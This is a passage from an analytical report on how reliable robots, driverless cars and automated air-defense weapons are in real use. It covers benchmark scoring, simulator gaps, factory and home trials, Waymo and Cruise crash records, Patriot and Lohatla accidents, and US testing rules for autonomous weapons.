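Each term is 0 or 1. For goal *i*, *g* is 1 if the goal is met, *p* is 1 if an object that should stand upright does so, and *h* is 1 if the robot did not drop or mishandle a fragile or otherwise critical object. Suppose a robot has to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close the cabinet. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer first and leaves the cabinet open. *Q* is 3/4 because the robot met three of the four goals, while *sQ* is 2/4 because *h* is 0 for the mixer.

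Across 20 tasks, the winner's average score fell only from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. The reductions were small partly because the robots met so few goals that there was little credit to remove. On the kitchen task, the winner's score dropped from 0.275 to 0.175 and the runner-up's from 0.200 to 0.050. On 17 of the 20 tasks, the winner committed at least one violation with an object it was supposed to handle.

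The researchers also propose a third score that gives credit for leaving other objects, such as a chopping board, undisturbed. The winner scored 0.389 on cooking cabbage despite meeting none of the goals, because it got credit for objects that stayed in place. A robot that never moved would get all of that credit. Reporting the number of violations beside the success rate is easier to interpret.

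More capable policies have the same problem. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that 15 policies with success rates above 90% on the LIBERO tasks broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. The safest of them succeeded in 97.6% of attempts and broke a rule in 18.0%. Even if every failed attempt broke a rule, at least 15.6% of its attempts succeeded while breaking one. On another set of household tasks, the policy with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine for safety.

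Moving robots also bump into things during successful runs. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested navigation programs in simulation, and 38.5% to 56.8% of each program's successful runs included a collision. The program that reached its goal most often also had the highest share of successful runs with a collision. Not every contact does harm, though. A robot may have to touch a mattress to pick something up from a bed, so Rasouli and colleagues count consequences, such as a dropped board, instead of contacts. *OopsieVerse* (2026) similarly simulates damage to objects and reports how often a policy completes its task without causing any.

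A success rate also does not show why attempts failed. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings of the competition winner. Failed grasps affected the most tasks, often because a book or another flat object lay where the gripper could not get under it. In some recordings, the robot mixed up two chores and put a shoe in the fridge. Better depth perception might fix the failed grasps but would not stop the robot from mixing up chores.

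### What simulated scores can predict

When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning policy with its published settings in the official simulator, its scores on three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that small differences between runs in lighting, shadows or the look of objects changed the policy's behavior. A score that varies this much between runs of the same simulator is a poor predictor of how well the policy will work on a physical robot.

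Simulated physics adds further errors. Engineers have to set the friction, mass and contact behavior of every object, and the competition's simulator treats most objects as rigid, which is a poor model of a shirt or a slice of bread. A single programming choice can also change the results greatly. *Successful but Unsafe* compared the usual rule, which lets a robot slide along an obstacle it touches, with one that makes the obstacle block it. The share of runs in which the robot got stuck rose from 4–6% to 43–71%.

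A simulator also contains only what its developers thought of. *Understanding Robots* describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every floor until it reached one very rough carpet. The team then bought a range of carpets for testing. NVIDIA points out that if a policy is trained and tested in the same simulated world, a high score may show only that the policy has memorized how that world looks.

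Even the ranking of two models can differ between simulated and physical tests. With ordinary training recordings, π0.5 succeeded in 47.8% of attempts in Tommoro's simulated tests and GR00T N1.5 in 0.5%. On the physical robot, GR00T succeeded in 33.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 19.6%. The simulated and physical tasks were different, so the simulator may not be the cause of the reversal. But a buyer who relied on the simulated ranking would have chosen the model that did worse on the conveyor.

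Some simulators predict real-world performance much better. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, results from one called PolaRiS correlate well with performance on physical robots. Developers can check a simulator by running several policies both in it and on physical robots, then comparing the rankings. A simulator that passes this check for picking up blocks may still fail it for folding towels, so developers have to repeat the check for each kind of task.

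Simulation is useful mainly because it lets developers run many more trials. A thousand simulated attempts cost little and can run in parallel, while a thousand physical ones would take six robots more than a week at Pantograph's pace. Developers can also change only the lighting or the wording of an instruction to learn why a policy fails. NVIDIA makes this argument for its own test platform, RoboLab, and has a commercial interest in simulation, but the argument is sound. Developers can use simulated tests to compare versions and find weaknesses, and save physical trials for the reliability figure they intend to publish.

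Unsafe successes are also easier to detect in simulation. The program records every object's position and every contact, so it can register a dropped knife that a person scoring a video might miss. It can also repeat a dangerous mistake a thousand times without causing physical damage.

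## The record of robots in factories, warehouses, homes and on roads

A robot at work deals with a schedule, a building and objects that its developers only partly control. Its record is therefore better evidence of reliability than a benchmark result, though the company that sells the robot usually decides which figures to publish.

One of the longest work records for a humanoid robot belongs to Figure 02, which worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its maker, Figure, reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded. BMW Group gives about the same totals.

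The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, although Figure describes an 11-month deployment. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so it completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging 150 seconds each. BMW's line required 84-second cycles. If every cycle met that requirement, loading took only 700 of the 1,250 hours. The robot may have spent the rest waiting for the line, or some cycles may have been slower.

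Figure's targets were more than 99% correct loading per shift and no interventions. At 240 cycles a shift, a robot that just reached 99% would still load two or three fixtures wrongly. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure did not share how well the robots met these targets, so outsiders cannot calculate a mean time between interventions (MTBI).

Figure disclosed more about the hardware. The forearm failed most often because it packs three joints, cables and electronics into a small, hot space. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Figure describes the failures as "minimal" but gives no number.

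BMW also adapted the plant, with changes that included extra barriers and partitions and better 5G coverage, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. BMW had chosen the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. BMW concludes that humanoids can do precise, repetitive work safely, but part of that safety came from the barriers.

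The follow-up task at Spartanburg is harder. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes Figure 03 picking unsorted components out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. At its Leipzig plant, BMW is testing Hexagon's AEON, a humanoid that moves on wheels.

### Warehouses and electronics factories

Nomagic, a Polish company, uses a vision-language-action model (VLA) in warehouses that serve paying customers. In May 2026, it announced that one of these customers is the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron (Nomagic, 2026). The company aimed the model at the most common situations in which its robots get stuck and call a person. According to Nomagic, this roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robots themselves (Fortune, 2026).

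This result is useful because it comes from live operations and measures something customers pay for. But cutting calls from ten an hour to five has a very different value from cutting them from two a day to one. The figure also excludes interventions with other causes, such as a jammed conveyor.

The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has published more detailed numbers. In June 2026, it livestreamed several humanoids for six days as they worked in tablet quality inspection at a factory in Nanchang. AgiBot (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about six failures.

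A success rate per task doesn't account for downtime. For another production line, an announcement carried by AAP gives a success rate above 99.9%, about 3,000 units per shift and a downtime loss below 4%. At those limits, the line would lose about three units a shift to failed tasks and about 120 to downtime, so the downtime figure would be more useful to a factory manager. Abdullahi notes in *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* that many of AgiBot's endurance and deployment claims come from the company itself, and that customers still have to reproduce them.

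AgiBot's robots did less well in a 24-hour shift in a shop, which only four of six finished. The six worked at most 144 hours in total, or 72 hours for each of the two that dropped out. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, has completed an eight-hour robot shift in a factory. Even if nobody had to help, eight hours would be enough to show only that the MTBI is at least about 2.7 hours, with 95% confidence. A single shift can show that a robot is able to do the job, but measuring how often it needs help takes weeks of shifts.

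### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had never collected data. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The rules were stricter than those of many benchmarks. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no partial credit and counted any intervention for safety as a failure. The graders did not know which model they were scoring. Each task had its own definition of success:

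| Task | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Towels | Four corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side |

If a task counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a robot with a 96% chance of picking up each toy has only a 56% chance of clearing a room of 14 toys.

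To find out where the ability came from, Figure also trained two policies on the same task recordings, which it had collected elsewhere. One started from random values and succeeded in 9% of trials. The other had first learned from Index, Figure's large dataset of human behavior. The training was otherwise the same, so Index most likely caused the improvement.

The 420 trials were not independent, because an average of 14 took place in each home. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.2, the trials would provide about as much information as 117 independent ones, and the true success rate could lie anywhere from 47% to 65%, which is still far above 9%.

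Other people in the industry say that the model does not generalize at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). If Figure's numbers are right, that goes too far, because the model transferred known chores to homes, furniture and objects that were all new. But Figure trained the model separately for each of the three chores, so the test is no evidence that the robot could do a fourth.

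The videos also show how much people still contribute. In one, described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), staff scattered the objects and handed the robot its basket. The robot missed the last object, then changed its angle and picked it up, a kind of recovery that many policies lack. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* considers 56% too low for everyday chores and reports that Figure itself does not regard general humanoid robotics as solved.

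### Comparing tasks

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, compared robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI. They assessed how reliable and fast the best robot was at each task, and whether it had transferred to new places or objects. These are some of their findings:

| Task | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse goods | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of kinds of object, in a building arranged for robots |
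| Folding napkins (Dyna) | 99.4% over 24 hours | 60% of a person's | Worked in an office lobby and a parking lot |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | Several times slower | 50 new items in a new home |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | About 95% | A quarter of a person's | Not shown |
| Precision tasks such as turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% | A fifth of a person's | Not shown |
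| Delivering food on wheels | High, but robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h | Small zones in a few cities |

The percentages come from different tests, several of them run by the developers, so small differences between rows mean little. The figure for warehouse picking is based on interviews with roboticists. Rivière and Denain infer that underwater vehicles and robots that transport people inside buildings are highly reliable because these machines have stayed in use. This evidence is weaker, because a company can keep an unreliable robot in service by paying people to rescue it.

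Rivière and Denain conclude that a robot's speed matters less than transfer, its ability to handle objects and settings it wasn't trained on. A slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day, and someone who is out of the house may not care whether the laundry takes ten minutes or an hour. But a household robot that needs new training whenever its owner buys a different duvet is of little use. In February 2026, they found that most demonstrations showed robots trained for one task in one setting. Figure's home test is stronger evidence of transfer than most of what they had then, but its success rate was far below that of warehouse robots.

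Machines that mainly move around reached the market before machines that handle objects because moving around tolerates larger position errors. A delivery robot can cross a room ten centimeters off course without consequences, but a gripper that is ten centimeters off misses the glass.

Dyna's towel-folding business shows how well robots can do a narrow task. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. About 2,000 failed, but a badly folded towel can be folded again.

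### Remote operators

Many robots that companies describe as autonomous can get help from human operators. An operator may answer a question ("Is this the right parcel?"), watch the robot and intervene if necessary, or steer it directly. Direct steering relies most on the network, because every movement has to wait for a command to arrive.

Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, and said that many unusual situations required remote control. The company 1X plans to sell its NEO home robot for $20,000 with only basic autonomy. Owners will be able to schedule an expert to operate the robot remotely for harder chores, so a stranger may see inside their home through its cameras.

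The amount of help determines whether a robot saves any labor. If each robot calls every *T* minutes on average and a call takes *h* minutes, one operator can serve at most

$$N = \frac{T}{h}$$

robots. With a call every hour and three minutes per call, the limit is 20. Halving the calls, as Nomagic reports, would raise it to 40. The best humanoid in the conveyor test needed help every 2.3 minutes, so an operator who took 30 seconds each time could look after four.

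These limits assume that calls arrive evenly, but one event can make many robots in a fleet call at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars reached traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo's software can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. A company therefore has to staff for the worst hour or give each robot something safe to do while it waits.

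### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of AI controlling heavy machines around people. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its remote staff answer questions and suggest routes, but the software on the car drives.

Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. By September 2025, the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

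The comparison depends on the human crash rate, which is hard to measure because human drivers' minor crashes often go unreported, while Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government. The researchers start with police records from similar roads, adjust for where in each city the cars drive, and then correct for unreported crashes. The US traffic safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If police recorded two injury crashes per million miles, the corrected rate would be 2 / 0.68, or about 2.9. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, so the result for serious injuries depends much less on this correction.

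Critics also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would be a harder standard. Another objection is that Waymo employees did much of the analysis, though crash reports are public and outsiders can check them. An average can also hide a specific dangerous behavior. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. A driver can do this many times before hitting anyone, so the crash rate would not have revealed it.

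The reductions are too large for these objections to explain entirely. They support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. They are weaker evidence of how the cars would perform on motorways, in snow or in cities where Waymo had not yet driven.

### Why deaths are harder to measure

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to measure them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, the fleet must drive this far without a single death:

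$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths on average over 127 million miles, so Waymo's record up to that point was too short to show whether its cars were less deadly. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If every fatal crash involving a Waymo counted, the tally of miles without a death would have restarted at zero, even though the Waymo was stationary.

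Software updates also make safety harder to prove, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone could not prove cars safe before they went on sale, so developers would also need other methods. One practical option is to count serious injuries instead of deaths, since they are far more common. Injury counts can mislead, however, if a machine avoids ordinary crashes but occasionally makes a deadly mistake that no person would make.

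### The Cruise crash

Such a mistake helped end Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

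According to a technical review that Cruise commissioned, the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the road, but this was a different kind of crash. The car's motors and brakes worked, and no check of speed or steering limits would have stopped it, because the movement was slow and ordinary.

A driver who had just hit someone would normally stay put and look for the person. The software needed a similar rule to keep the car still after any contact with a pedestrian until the car or a remote operator had located that person. Pulling over, which was designed to be the safe response, was safe only if the software had classified the crash correctly.

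Cruise's staff did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What the successful robots have in common

The robots with the best records work in places that people have limited or arranged for them. BMW put up partitions, warehouses store goods in standard containers, and Waymo operates in areas it has mapped. Most of them also repeat a few tasks, and a person is available when they get stuck.

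Mistakes in factories and warehouses also usually do little harm. A robot can refold a towel, and an arm that stops in front of a shelf endangers nobody. But a driverless car can kill someone by steering wrongly or block an ambulance by stopping. This is one reason driverless cars needed more than a decade of development and millions of test miles before they carried the public.

Homes are difficult because people won't rebuild them to suit a robot, so the robot has to cope with whatever is there. Index raised Figure's success rate from 9% to 56% without any changes to the homes, so better training can replace some of the preparation that factories do. But the robot still failed at nearly half its chores, and someone at home would have to finish them.

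## Weapons failures at the software-hardware interface

Nobody can arrange a battlefield to suit a machine the way BMW arranged its plant, and a weapon's mistakes are often irreversible. Armies have nonetheless used highly automated air defenses since the 1980s, and public inquiries into accidents involving these systems describe in unusual detail how errors pass from software to hardware.

### From a detection to a launch

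The best-documented example is Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how it reaches a decision. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In outline, an engagement has five stages:

| Stage | What happens | How an error passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Radar detects an object and follows its movement | The software may classify something that isn't there |
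| Classify | Software compares the track with stored criteria and labels it | The crew's screen may show a friendly aircraft as a missile |
| Authorize | The crew adds outside information, applies the rules of engagement and decides | The crew may approve a wrong label |
| Release | A launcher fires | Only an order to abort can still prevent a hit |
| Guide | The missile tracks the target and steers towards it | The missile may find a different object nearby |

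Patriot has two operating modes, which differ at the third stage. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it will launch if the operator hesitates.

### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot missile battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

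Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. An hour has 36,000 ticks, so after *T* hours the time error and the resulting position error were:

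$$\Delta t \approx 9.54 \times 10^{-8} \times 36{,}000\,T, \qquad \Delta x = v\,\Delta t$$

Here *v* is the Scud's speed. The position error mattered because the radar looked for the Scud only within a small predicted area, the "range gate", and ignored everything outside it. GAO calculated how far this area shifted:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
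| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached half the range gate, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters a second. GAO gives a lower speed elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, at which the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, still more than four times the limit.

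The fault had stayed dormant because Patriot's designers expected the system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. An hour after a restart, the error was only 7 meters. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles that flew at five times the speed of sound. Neither a test lasting a few hours nor the one-hour runs that now count as long tests for robots would have revealed the fault.

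US crews also had little data on how their Patriots were performing. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data reached the US office responsible for Patriot's software on February 11, two weeks before the attack. The data showed a 20% shift after eight hours.

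Since the error grew in proportion to time, a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20. Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, a day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

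A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the error small and, unlike the corrected software, could have been sent as a message. Restarting might still not have saved the barracks, because tracking a missile does not guarantee hitting it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, notes that the Scuds of 1991 broke up in flight, which made them harder to hit. The fault was an ordinary arithmetic error and did not involve AI.

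### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the plane's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat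 from Iraq.

Patriot then sent the plane a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and got no answer. The plane's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF channel that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that channel too. The computer counted the lack of an answer as evidence that the Tornado was a hostile missile.

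The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the plane as a missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and no view of the wider airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it used AI. The crew fired in self-defense, as the rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

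US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry lists eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the planning of the plane's route. The British account is more convincing, because the failed transponder alone doesn't explain why the software classified a descending aircraft as a missile.

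The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby to allow a second check before anything fired, but left the rest of the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

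The missile searched for a ballistic missile that existed only in the computer, and the guidance stage steered it to the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took no disciplinary action. The Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

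### Why the crews relied on automatic mode

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. The designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where confusion with friendly aircraft was much less likely. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against the Scuds in 1991. Hawley describes how the Army's pride in the results turned into unwarranted trust. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less, although Hawley had warned of the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper.

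The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews in Iraq did not face. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. When real targets are so rare, even a tiny error rate does harm, as with the runtime monitors that raise mostly false alarms. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,500 flights. But by Hawley's count it made only 11 engagements in total, so 18% of its engagements hit friendly aircraft.

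The Army already knew that its identification equipment was unreliable. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a July 2003 Army briefing cited too few positive identifications of aircraft in exercises and recommended operating Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that years of poor training results had not led to a lasting fix.

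The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley accepts that crews need to question the system, but doubts that people can supervise it reliably, because they have to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then take over within a minute. After the second shootdown, the Air Force had to approve every launch. That protected aircraft, but approval could take too long to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley reports that in later tests of Patriot's software, crews still made errors like those of 2003.

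Giving operators more control will not help much if their only information is the computer's label. A person took part in the decision to fire on the Tornado, but the Patriot crew lacked the data links that might have shown that the aircraft was friendly. Neither shootdown involved a trained neural network, since Patriot was applying criteria that people had programmed. A trained classifier might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile more accurately, but the transponder would still have failed, and the officer still would not have known what "ready" would do.

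### The runaway gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa. Lekota, the minister of defense, gave the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barreled 35-millimeter guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, to fire at ground targets. All were set to manual, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place. On the electric setting, the barrels can move and a computer keeps them within preset boundaries.

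The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shots in less than a second, while a later news report gives eight shells in two seconds.

Suspicion quickly fell on the software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrading South African air defense guns in the 1990s, told ITWeb he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. Young couldn't believe that the cause was purely mechanical. The local agent of the gun's manufacturer, Oerlikon, did not respond to ITWeb. Jim O'Halloran, an air defense specialist at the publisher Jane's, thought a simple mechanical failure was more likely, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

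In January 2008, a military board of inquiry blamed a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had neither told South Africa about that failure nor explained how to prevent it. A police investigation also blamed a mechanical fault and ruled out both software and negligence (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*).

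Young still alleged negligence. End stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a safe arc, had apparently not been in place. The government published the findings without the full report, which might have settled the question. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* describes how, years later, a new defense minister confirmed only that the report was complete, while an opposition party was still demanding its release. Outsiders therefore can't check how the investigators ruled out a software fault, or why the clamp did not hold the barrels.

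A mechanical cause is nevertheless much better supported than a software one. Two investigations concluded that the cause was mechanical, and the sheared pins in other guns are physical evidence of a common weakness. Young's memories of earlier trials suggest that such a gun could run away, but they don't explain why this one did. End stops would have limited the gun's swing whether the fault was mechanical or in the software, just as hardware interlocks would have protected the Therac-25's patients from more than one bug. Nothing published suggests that AI was involved.

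### Autonomous boats and drones in 2025

The US Navy wants fleets of small boats that can move in groups without a person steering each one. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat ran into it at speed and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

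Reuters published video of the collision and cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. Two other unnamed people said the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

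The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reports a different problem in an earlier Navy exercise. According to the Daily Upside's summary, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, more than a dozen boats using Lattice, software from the American weapons company Anduril, automatically went idle in May 2025 when they did not follow their instructions. Idling is a reasonable default for one boat in open water, but a group of drifting boats can endanger other vessels. Crews were still towing boats to shore the next morning, according to *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post about the Journal's report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

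Anduril's aircraft have had failures too, most of them described in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*:

| Date and machine | What happened | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Ghost X helicopter drone | Spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Rotor fault | Anduril says it fixed the fault |
| August 2025, unmanned fighter jet | Engine damage before a planned test flight | Mechanical fault | Anduril calls test failures an essential part of development |
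| November 2025, two Altius drones | One fell 8,000 feet and another spiraled to the ground in separate tests in Florida | Not published | Anduril calls them isolated examples among hundreds of tests |

Anduril reasonably argues that developers test machines partly to find their limits, so a crash in a test is weaker evidence against a weapon than a crash in use. The company also cites more than 2,000 hours of earlier Altius flights but does not give their results. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from those hours.

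In Ukraine, about 40 of Anduril's early Ghost drones performed poorly when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 had solved the problems. Britain's defense ministry reports that the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with its Altius drones.

No published explanation for these failures involves a bad decision by a trained model. The Ghost X and the jet had mechanical faults, and the early Ghosts lost a signal they needed for navigation. The boats' problems appear to have arisen mainly where one company's software had to work with another's, although the public accounts contain too little detail to rule out a mistake by an AI component. The Altius crashes remain unexplained.

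## Testing autonomous weapons before use

The Patriot missile system failed in 1991 and 2003 under conditions its designers had not planned for, such as running continuously for 100 hours. Tests before use should reveal such weaknesses. The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

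The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a specific formation of tanks. If the operator can specify only "tanks", the weapon is autonomous. The directive determines which types of weapon need an extra review. It doesn't ban any, though many people inside and outside the department believe it does, according to Lawfare.

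*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by September 3, but there was no public sign of it by early December.

### What the department has to show

| Subject | Requirement in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Engineers verify both, including their resistance to cyberattack |
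| Operational tests | Conditions are realistic, with an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes its attack within the limits its commander intends, or else stops or asks an operator |
| Controls | Trained operators can understand the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off |
| Corrections | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways |
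| After fielding | The department monitors for changes that call for new tests |

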